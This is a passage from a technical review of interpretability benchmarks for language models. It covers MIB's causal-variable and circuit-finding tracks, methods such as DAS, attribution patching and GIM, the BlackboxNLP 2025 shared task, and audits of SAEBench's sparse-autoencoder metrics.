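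A shortage of training data is a less likely reason for the gap between neurons and latents. An SAE has far more latents than the activation has numbers, so a mask over latents has more values to fit than a mask over neurons, and the colour task has only 110 training questions. But the gap was 9 to 14 points on ARC, which has 20 times as many questions, and 6 to 12 points on the colour task.

Results from a newer method suggest that learning features without labels isn't the main obstacle. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests MFA, which describes activations by the region they fall in and the directions in which they vary there. With the same kind of mask, MFA consistently beat the unsupervised baselines on MIB's multiple-choice and city tasks, and was often competitive with supervised methods. The comparison somewhat favours MFA, because the researchers fitted it to the benchmark's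 training prompts, while the public SAEs were trained on general text. The paper also reports scores on the validation data MIB provides for tuning rather than on the private test set.

The neurons' lead doesn't mean that individual neurons represent anything meaningful. Mueller and colleagues added no penalty for using many features, so a mask could select a large share of an activation, as one of Chaudhary and Geiger's masks did. Mueller and colleagues conclude that neurons can be useful units of analysis, but their results better support the narrower claim that swapping a large group of neurons works better than swapping a selection of SAE latents.

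### Is there a carry to find?

All the methods did poorly on the carry. In the preprint, DAS and the three masks averaged between 31% and 33% on Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues called "at chance". They suggested that Llama-3.1 did better because its tokenizer keeps a number such as 42 as one token, while Gemma-2's splits it into digits. In the conference version, Gemma-2's scores range from 39% for PCA to 56% for DAS, and Llama-3.1's DAS score is 54%, so the DAS scores no longer show a disadvantage from splitting numbers into digits.

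Even these higher scores are weak evidence that the models use a carry. Half of the test pairs combine random sums, and in half of those the two sums have the same carry, so the answer shouldn't change. A method with no effect would score about 25% overall, close to the full vector's 27% on Gemma-2.

In the other half of the pairs, the carry always differs. One example pairs 17+75 with 11+71. Removing the carry from 17+75 should change the answer from 92 to 82, but 11+71 is also 82, so a method that copied the finished answer without isolating the carry would pass. The same is true of another published pair, 27+64 and 21+60. If all the pairs in this half are built this way, copying the finished answer would score about 50% overall. The masks reached only 55% to 58% at their best layers on the two models. DAS reached 69% on Gemma-2 and 65% on Llama-3.1, which is more encouraging, but its averages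 are barely above 50%.

The paper's main text also has a small error in its definition of the carry, which it sets to 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 10. This leaves out sums such as 13+27. The appendix has the correct rule. If the data followed the main text, about 9% of sums would have the wrong carry.

Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons for the low scores. The models may not use a carry, since a network doesn't have to add the way children are taught to in school. Or they may store the carry in a form that no linear subspace captures, and a more flexible featurizer could then find it.

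### What DAS's training rewards

DAS trains on swaps to raise the probability of the program's answer, and the benchmark counts how often swaps produce that answer. The masks also train on swaps, but they can only choose among existing features, while DAS can create new directions. Mueller and colleagues therefore aren't surprised that DAS ranks first.

Scoring on new examples detects a method that has memorised its training pairs, but not a direction that changes the answer more than the model's own computation would. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows how such directions arise. Suppose the activations on two prompts differ by (3, −2), and raising either number by 1 raises the score of the new answer by 1. Copying both numbers raises the score by 3 − 2 = 1. Copying only the first raises it by 3, because the second no longer lowers it by 2. Part of an activation can thus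 have a larger effect than the whole. Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect will tend to find such parts, even with a single linear direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on pairs it had not trained on. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B read a movie review, and they compared the effect of each swap with the effect of replacing the whole review. At the last state before the output, DAS moved the model's answer almost three times as far as replacing the review did. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, copying the entire activation had 10% of the effect of replacing the review, while DAS had 86%. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect the network itself produces.

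These experiments measure how far the answer's score moves, while MIB counts matching answers, so their results can't be converted into points on MIB. A lead over the full vector can also be legitimate. In the salmon example, copying the full vector may transfer both the position and the letter, and only a method that separates them will produce C. But averaging over layers gives DAS credit for every layer where its swaps succeed, including any layer where the network doesn't use the variable. Part of DAS's 33-point lead over the full vector on the answer position could come from such layers.

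The broader finding about multiple-choice questions doesn't depend on DAS. On Gemma-2, both DAS and full-vector copying show the answer position first at the correct option's letter and then, from the middle layers, at the last token of the prompt. The answer letter appears at the last token in later layers. The position also comes before the letter in the program, and full-vector copying involves no training that could have created this order.

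### Featurizers that can do the task themselves

MIB accepts any reversible featurizer, including non-linear ones. This makes it possible to find variables that linear methods miss, but a sufficiently flexible featurizer can also do the model's work for it. The proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such a featurizer can match almost any network to almost any algorithm has five assumptions:

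1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, so no information is lost.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce any desired output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the featurizer compute the entire input from the activation, and the third lets it set the activation to one that produces the required answer. For 17+25, it could recover both numbers, do the addition itself, and make the model output 32. The model would appear to have a carry even if it never computed one.

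The theorem shows only that a suitable featurizer exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. The experiments suggest that learning one can be practical. In a task like the one with Mary and John, the algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order of the names. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn this task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer featurizer made it match the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including before training. The algorithm could also be aligned with Pythia models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task.

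MIB's unseen names are a stricter test than the held-out examples in these experiments, because a featurizer can't pass by memorising which names go together. It could still learn to compare any two names in an activation, which would work just as well on new names. Held-out data can therefore show that a featurizer has learned a general rule, but not whether the network or the featurizer performs the computation.

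Restricting featurizers to linear ones is a better safeguard. In the same experiments, linear featurizers came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability. DAS and the masks over neurons and principal components are linear. The SAE's encoder isn't, but its developers trained it without reference to the task, and the mask only chooses among its latents. The objection therefore hardly affects the comparison between latents and neurons.

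The safeguard isn't complete. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* mentions that even linear featurizers sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network solved the task. A linear method will also miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, linear featurizers no longer found the comparisons at the third layer, while non-linear ones found them at every layer. Either the linear method missed them there or the non-linear one computed them itself, and the scores alone don't show which.

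Researchers now face this choice on MIB too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that featurizers with non-linear parts substantially improved results on the variable track of an open competition based on the benchmark. As with HyperDAS, a useful control would be to train the same featurizers on a network with random weights and see how much of the score remains. MIB would need a small change to allow this, because it discards every prompt that the model answers wrongly, and a random network would answer nearly all of them wrongly.

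## Which methods best find the parts of a model that perform a task?

Attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much each connection in a model affects its answer, has done best overall. In MIB's circuit track, it found circuits that behave much more like the full model than random circuits do. It also beat a method that doesn't measure causal effects. Its results are weaker on unfamiliar tasks, and the ranking of the top methods depends on how researchers score a circuit.

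### From a circuit to a score

The nodes of a circuit are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The edges are the connections that carry one node's output to another. To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues run the model on a prompt but give every edge outside the circuit the value it has on a counterfactual input. In the task with Mary and John, for example, Mary gives away the apple in the counterfactual, so the answer changes from "Mary" to "John". If the circuit contains everything needed for the task, the model should still answer "Mary".

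The measure m is the model's logit for Mary (its raw score for that token) minus its logit for John. Faithfulness is a ratio of differences in m:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

In the empty circuit, every edge has its counterfactual value. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's preference for Mary, and 1 means it matches the full model.

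Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plot it against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −4 for the empty circuit, and a method proposes circuits of three sizes:

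| Share of edges | m | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 0 |

To get each area, multiply the gap between neighbouring sizes by the average of the two values:

CPR = 0.4 × (0.5 + 1.5)/2 + 0.5 × (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.025

CMD = 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5)/2 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.325

A second method whose circuits matched the model exactly at all three sizes would have a perfect CMD of 0, but its CPR would be only 0.9. The first method gets a higher CPR because its middle circuit favors Mary more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when a circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. CPR is therefore suited to finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD to finding every part that affects the answer. Mueller and colleagues build circuits from the edges with the highest scores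 for CPR and from those with the largest absolute scores for CMD, so the two measures are usually computed on different circuits.

Both measures depend mostly on large circuits. With MIB's ten sizes, circuits with 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges account for 85% of the weight, and those with 5% or less account for about 7%. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) object to this weighting because a circuit is meant to narrow behaviour down to a few parts. They propose a score that gives small circuits more weight.

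The weights also explain the scores of random circuits. The 100% circuit is the full model, so its faithfulness is always 1. A method that recovered nothing at any smaller size would therefore get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits get almost exactly these scores on most tasks, which means that even half of a model's edges, chosen at random, recover almost nothing.

### How the methods rank connections

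Exact activation patching sets one edge at a time to its counterfactual value and measures how much m falls. This needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, so they could use exact patching only on the two smallest models and the small model with a known circuit.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effects for all edges at once. For an edge from node u to node v, it computes:

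score = (a_u − a′_u) · (slope of m with respect to v's input)

Here a_u is u's output on the original prompt, and a′_u is its output on the counterfactual prompt. One backward pass, the calculation developers use in training, gives every slope.

The estimate fails when the slope changes between the edge's original and counterfactual values. Suppose an edge carries a value of 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. As the value rises from 0 to 1, m rises by 3, then stays flat. Exact patching measures an effect of 3. EAP uses only the slope at 2, which is 0, so it gives the edge a score of 0.

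Integrated gradients (IG) fix this by averaging the slope over several points between the two values. At 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the slopes are 3, 3, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 1.5, by the difference of 2 gives the correct effect of 3. MIB tests two versions, each with five points. EAP-IG-inputs blends only the vectors that enter the first layer, and the model computes the rest. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations at each layer in turn, which multiplies the compute needed by the number of layers.

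Node attribution patching (NAP) scores individual neurons instead of edges. Adding a neuron to a circuit also adds its share of every outgoing edge from its node, including edges that are unnecessary for the task, so these circuits grow quickly.

Information flow routes (IFR) scores an edge from u to v by how close u's output is to v's total input, assuming that a closer match means u contributed more of that input. It doesn't use counterfactuals or gradients. A large contribution to v may still have no effect on the model's answer.

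Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a mask over all the edges together, giving each edge a probability of belonging to the circuit. Training rewards masks that leave the model's output unchanged while keeping few edges. UGS needs too much memory for the larger models.

### Better than random, and better than similarity

These are CMD scores on the public test set, so lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2, Mary and John | Llama-3.1, Mary and John | Llama-3.1, arithmetic | Llama-3.1, colour questions | Llama-3.1, easy science | Llama-3.1, hard science |
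|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | – | – | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| UGS | 0.03 | – | – | – | – | – |
| NAP | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| NAP with IG | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
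| IFR | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

EAP-IG-inputs beat random circuits on all 11 combinations of model and task in this track of MIB. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues also describe IFR as significantly better than random, but it did worse than random on three of the 11 combinations.

Attribution patching has an advantage over IFR in this comparison because it ranks edges by the estimated effect of giving them counterfactual values, and the benchmark tests circuits by giving edges the same kind of values. IFR never uses the counterfactual input. The choice of replacement value makes a large difference. When Mueller and colleagues computed EAP scores with each node's average activation instead of its counterfactual one, EAP's CMD on GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29.

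Node-level circuits do poorly on CMD but not on CPR, although Mueller and colleagues write that they do poorly on all metrics. With Llama-3.1 on the colour questions, NAP with IG had the highest CPR of any method, at 1.87 compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs. It also had the highest CPR with Gemma-2 on the same questions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

EAP-IG-inputs had an average CMD of 0.02 on the five combinations with familiar tasks (arithmetic and the Mary and John sentences). Its average on the six with unfamiliar tasks (the multiple-choice questions) was 0.11, which is still far better than random.

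The gap may exist because methods were tuned to the familiar tasks, but other differences between the tasks could also explain it. The colour task has very little training data. Science questions vary much more than sums or sentences built from templates, so a single circuit may not suit them all. The difficulty also depends on the model. With Gemma-2, EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.04 on easy science questions, as good as its result on the Mary and John sentences.

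Integrated gradients clearly helped on some familiar tasks. With Qwen-2.5 on the Mary and John sentences, they lowered EAP's CMD from 0.15 to 0.02. On the unfamiliar tasks, plain EAP's average CMD was slightly better than that of EAP-IG-inputs on the public test (0.10 versus 0.11) but worse on the private test (0.13 versus 0.11). EAP-IG-inputs had better CPR on all six unfamiliar combinations in the public test. It is the safer choice, but its advantage in matching the full model is small outside the familiar tasks.

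CMD scores mostly changed little between the public and private tests, as expected if the methods found something general. CPR scores fell in one case, hard science questions with Llama-3.1, where EAP-IG-inputs went from 0.98 to 0.31 and EAP from 0.82 to 0.26, close to the random score of 0.25. Their CMD scores on the same questions hardly changed. Because several methods dropped at once, the cause may be the test run or the data, and the evaluation is worth repeating.

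### A model with a known circuit

Faithfulness can't show directly whether a method found the right edges, because nobody knows the complete circuit in an ordinary language model. Mueller and colleagues therefore followed a project called InterpBench and trained a small model to solve the Mary and John task with a circuit they had chosen in advance. The model has six layers with four attention heads each. They scored each method with AUROC, which here measures how well the method ranks the true circuit's edges above the rest.

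| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 |
| EAP, learned replacement values | 0.77 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| IFR | 0.71 |
| NAP with IG | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| NAP | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

This ranking differs from the CMD ranking in two important ways. IFR ties with EAP-IG-inputs, so the large gap between them on ordinary models may partly reflect how MIB tests circuits. EAP does slightly better with average activations than with counterfactual ones, whereas by CMD it did much better with counterfactual ones. *CircuitKIT*, a 2026 software toolkit for circuit research, similarly warns that changing the replacement method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. However, the known circuit comes from one small, artificial model, and some of the differences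 in the table are small.

Exact patching's score is the most surprising, because the attribution methods are supposed to approximate it. Exact patching also did badly on Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49 on the Mary and John sentences, despite being the best method on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. That would make the scores noisy, but noise should pull AUROC towards 0.5. Exact patching's AUROC of 0.28 means it ranks true edges below false ones most of the time, which suggests a more systematic problem.

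Mueller and colleagues' other explanation is that exact patching measures each edge alone, while a circuit test changes many edges together. An edge can look unimportant when it is changed alone if another edge takes over its role. They point out that UGS evaluates many edges at once and still isn't the best method, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

### When one part covers for another

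Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how large this problem can be in GPT-2. A group of attention heads called name movers normally copies the answer, Mary, to the output. Other heads act as backups and contribute more to the output when the name movers are disabled. Patching each group alone gives the name movers an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so the backups look more important. The researchers then repeated the measurement while holding various later heads at their original values so they couldn't compensate. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16, and the backups' fell to 0.60.

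The same thing can happen within a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. If researchers suppress its attention to one token, the head shifts that attention to the other, and its output stays the same. The output changes only when they suppress attention to both. Each token therefore seems unimportant when tested separately, and the slopes that EAP relies on also shrink towards zero.

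The GIM method adjusts the backward pass in three ways. One change calculates gradients as if attention were spread more evenly, so that tokens with the same information no longer cancel each other out. Another treats the rescaling before each layer as fixed, because that rescaling otherwise amplifies the remaining parts when one is removed.

The third change corrects double counting. Suppose a model multiplies 4x by 5x. At x = 3 the product is 180, and setting x to 0 would lower it by 180. The slope at 3 is 120, so multiplying it by the change in x gives 360, twice the true effect. GIM divides the slope by two.

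On MIB's public test, GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs. The gain was larger on unfamiliar tasks (from 1.23 to 2.01) than on familiar ones (from 1.95 to 2.29). Edin and colleagues chose the method's main setting on two text-classification datasets outside MIB, so these gains probably don't come from tuning to the benchmark. But GIM's CMD was comparable to EAP-IG's. GIM seems to be better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters for CPR, but no better at finding circuits that behave like the full model.

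A high CPR score can also mean that circuits greatly overshoot the full model. GIM's CPR on the Mary and John sentences with Gemma-2 was 3.54, which works out to an average faithfulness of about 4.4 when the full model's fixed contribution is left out. Such circuits favour the right name several times as strongly as the full model does.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Entrants could submit up to twice a week for scoring on the private test set. Four teams entered ten methods in all.

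Three of the teams entered the circuit track, and their papers share the main title *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, its two IG versions and a learned mask initialized with the EAP-IG-inputs scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) scored whole paths from the model's input to its output instead of single edges.

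All three teams have private-test results for the same three combinations of model and task. These are the CPR scores:

| Method | GPT-2, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5, colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.39 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Mondorf and colleagues | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
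| Brunello and colleagues | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Mondorf and colleagues raised the average score from 1.59 to 1.83, but most of the gain came from GPT-2 on the Mary and John sentences, the most studied combination in the benchmark. Exact patching did almost as well there. The gain on the unfamiliar colour questions was only 0.04, and the average CMD stayed at 0.03. Their scores were no better on the public test than on the private one, so there is no sign that they overfitted the public data.

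Brunello and colleagues found that scoring whole paths worked well on GPT-2 and recovered the circuit that earlier researchers had described. On Qwen-2.5, the method's scores were not far above random, so success on GPT-2 does not reliably predict success on other models.

Nikankin and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores can be unstable. When they calculated the scores on ten different samples of the training data, 9.1% of edges for GPT-2 on the Mary and John sentences were helpful in some samples and harmful in others. They tried three remedies:

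- They dropped edges whose effect was not consistent across samples.
- They reserved a set share of each circuit for helpful edges.
- They replaced the usual step-by-step selection of edges with integer programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score.

On the public test, the combinations Nikankin and colleagues chose improved CMD on four of six model and task pairs, by at most 0.003, and made it worse on the other two. Their average CMD was slightly worse than the baseline's. Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores, but these were hardly more faithful. The team concludes that the edge scores are probably now the weak point, since selecting edges more carefully helps little when the scores are inaccurate.

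The organisers praised this entry's CMD scores on the private test, but the baselines beside them in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* match MIB's public-test scores. On eight of nine combinations, the entry scored within 0.01 of the private-test results that Mueller and colleagues published for EAP-IG-inputs. On the ninth, Llama-3.1 on the colour questions, the entry scored 0.45 and EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.14.

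In the causal-variable track, one team entered two non-linear extensions of DAS. On Llama-3.1, the simpler one raised the average score across layers from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country, and from 63% to 72% for its language. The more flexible one did no better on these, but it raised the score for the answer position in Llama-3.1's colour questions from 77% to 81%. For the carry in addition, the simpler version scored 53% and DAS scored 54%. The organisers ask for more controls before anyone concludes that these methods found variables the model uses.

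### Results from 2026

The MIB leaderboard stayed open after the competition, but BlackboxNLP's 2026 challenge was about reproducing published interpretability results. It encouraged entrants to test whether findings still hold when compared with stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones, and welcomed negative results.

Papers on new circuit methods have continued to use MIB's scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a gradient method, on Llama-3.1. Compared with the results in the original MIB paper, RelP had the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. Neither result changes the overall conclusion, since RelP is also an attribution method.

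JuntaLearner, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, evaluates sets of attention heads together. It first patches large sets, then identifies which heads tend to appear in the sets with the largest effects and gradually shrinks the sets. The method can find heads that back each other up without having to test every combination.

They also test whether the model needs the circuit, which MIB's faithfulness scores don't measure. A circuit can be enough to perform a task even if the model could perform it without that circuit, because other parts can take over. Their "kill" score measures how much performance the model loses when they patch the circuit itself. The "net" score subtracts the average damage to other tasks, so heads that the model needs for every task add little to a circuit's score.

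On MIB's public test, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat the published circuits of MAttr, another recent method, on kill, net and CMD. On a separate set of five tasks and three models, JuntaLearner beat EAP-IG and MAttr on kill and net. It only matched or beat exact patching of one head at a time there, so exact patching is a stronger baseline for whole heads than its poor result on the known circuit suggests.

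## How far can the benchmark scores themselves be trusted?

The scores are good evidence of large differences between methods but poor evidence of small ones. Two of the metrics in SAEBench, the benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), failed an audit in 2026. Most of the others are poor at distinguishing similar SAEs, and SAEs with partly random weights sometimes score about as well as trained ones. The main benchmarks' developers also invented several of the leading methods. Most results come from a few small models.

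### Why SAEBench relies on proxies

The direct way to grade an SAE would be to compare its dictionary with a list of the features that the model really uses. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Karvonen and colleagues instead test eight things that a good dictionary should make possible:

| Metric | Test | What it is a proxy for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with the SAE's reconstructions and see how well the model still predicts text | Keeping the information the model uses |
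| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a latent, then predicts which passages activate it | Latents that people can understand |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts using one to five latents | Having a latent for a known concept |
| Absorption | Find words that start with a letter but don't activate that letter's latent | General latents without gaps |
| RAVEL | Swap latents to change one fact about a city | Separate latents for related facts |
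| Unlearning | Suppress latents that are active on biology texts, then ask exam questions | Removing one kind of knowledge only |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Delete latents to correct a biased classifier | Separating two concepts that occur together |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete latents to damage one classifier and spare others | Separating concepts of the same kind |

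The last two were new. For SCR, suppose a classifier learns to recognise professions from texts in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It may rely partly on gender, and its accuracy on balanced texts is only 60%, while a classifier trained on balanced texts gets 95%. The researchers then set the SAE latents most associated with gender to zero. If accuracy rises to 74%, the SAE has closed 14 of the 35 missing points and scores 0.4.

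TPP uses one classifier per profession. If deleting the latents for "nurse" lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 10 points and the others' by 2 on average, the score is 0.08.

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct activations using only the first part of their dictionary, did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They did slightly worse than some other designs on reconstruction. This contrast was SAEBench's main argument for using many metrics, and it relied partly on the two metrics that later failed.

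### How much a score changes by chance

David Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, audited five of these metrics and the 113-dataset version of sparse probing that SAEBench added later. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The seed affects choices such as which examples a test uses, so any change in the score is noise.

On the original sparse probing test with one latent, the scores from the five runs averaged 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.009. When researchers compare two SAEs with one run each, both scores contain this noise, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 0.009, or about 0.013. Multiplying by 2.78, the usual factor for 95% confidence with five runs, gives a minimum reliable difference of 0.035. An SAE that scores 0.75 therefore isn't reliably better than one that scores 0.72. On the version with 113 datasets, the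 minimum is 0.004.

Averaging several runs lowers the minimum, but by less than Chanin suggests. For three runs per SAE, the paper gives a minimum of about 1.6 standard deviations, but its formula gives about 2.3.

This calculation covers only noise in the test. Retraining the same design with another seed produces a different SAE, which may score differently. To measure this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and tested them at several points in training. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of variant. Most of the rest came from the training seed or from fluctuations during training.

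| Metric | Average score | Minimum reliable difference | Variation due to the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | 27% |
| Probing, original version, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 5% |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | 25% |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 16% |
| SCR, deleting 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 9% |
| SCR, deleting 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | 5% |
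| TPP, deleting 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | 10% |

With 10 deleted latents, TPP's minimum reliable difference is larger than its average score. RAVEL's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the cause and isolation scores it averages had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. Runs that changed the target fact more often must also have disturbed other facts more often, so the differences cancelled out in the average.

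### When the seed picks the winner

On the original one-latent probing test, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner among the four Matryoshka variants. The same happened with SCR and TPP when Chanin deleted 10 latents. A researcher who trained each variant once would have recommended a different variant depending on the seed.

There were three different winners on nine of the 34 scores that Chanin compared. Picking winners at random would give three different ones 38% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 scores, and Chanin acknowledges that chance could explain the result. Better evidence comes from the original one-latent test, where 71% of the variation came from the training seed and only 5% from the variant.

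Chanin counts seven scores as able to tell the variants apart. Four are basic measures of the SAE, such as reconstruction error, two come from the 113-dataset probing test with one or five latents, and the last is RAVEL. RAVEL's place on this list is doubtful. Chanin estimated what chance would produce by treating every checkpoint as independent, but all the checkpoints from one training run share a seed. For RAVEL, the seed accounted for 26% of the variation, about the same as the variant, and rankings from different seeds barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.20.

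The four variants may be about equally good, in which case a metric that can't distinguish them isn't flawed. They differ consistently in reconstruction error, but nobody knows whether that makes one of them more useful.

Larger improvements can be distinguished from variation between training seeds. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changes how an SAE's encoder measures the match between an activation and a latent. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the average one-latent probing score over three seeds from 0.667 to 0.808, while scores varied by less than 0.01 between seeds. The automated interpretability score hardly changed, so even a large gain on one metric may not carry over to another.

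### Do better SAEs get better scores?

A metric can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested for this in two ways.

The first check was to follow four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Most scores rose, as they should. But when the tests deleted 500 latents, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on. When they deleted 10, TPP rose for all four SAEs, but SCR still fell for the two that weren't Matryoshka SAEs.

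The decline makes the scores a bad guide to when to stop training. Chanin writes that it implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but this goes too far, because the analysis leaves out the untrained starting point. In a separate check with 10 deleted latents, a randomised SAE scored close to zero on both metrics.

The second test used artificial activations, built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them, each with 4,096 latents, and measured how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones. A good metric should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order. These are the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

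| Metric | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the kind of concept |
| TPP, deleting 10 latents | −0.03 |
| TPP, deleting 500 latents | 0.60 |
| SCR, deleting 10 latents | 0.65 |
| SCR, deleting 500 latents | −0.64 |

TPP's correlation of 0.60 is less reassuring than it looks, because the correlation was 0.71 on features too rare for SAEs of this size to be expected to learn. TPP therefore seems to respond to something other than how well the SAE separates what it has learned. SCR does better when 10 latents are deleted, but even then it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

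Sparse probing passed this test, but its scores hit a ceiling. For single features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average match between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so Chanin couldn't check them this way.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers the 113-dataset probing test the most reliable of the metrics. It covers many more tasks than the original five datasets and uses more carefully chosen probe settings. But it uses only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent had the wrong one, the probing score stayed at 0.881 and the automated interpretability score didn't change, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A good probing score is therefore no evidence that a latent's direction would work for steering.

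Without SCR and TPP, three of the five metrics that favoured Matryoshka SAEs remain. The evidence on absorption is strong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the design cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B. But it notes that Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other SAEs on models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features.

### SAEs with random parts

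Another way to test a metric is to give it an SAE that should do badly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs while holding one part at or near random values. They used three controls:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
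- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

These are the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
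| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract says that the controls match trained SAEs, citing 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse on RAVEL, and the RAVEL score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did much worse on probing. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

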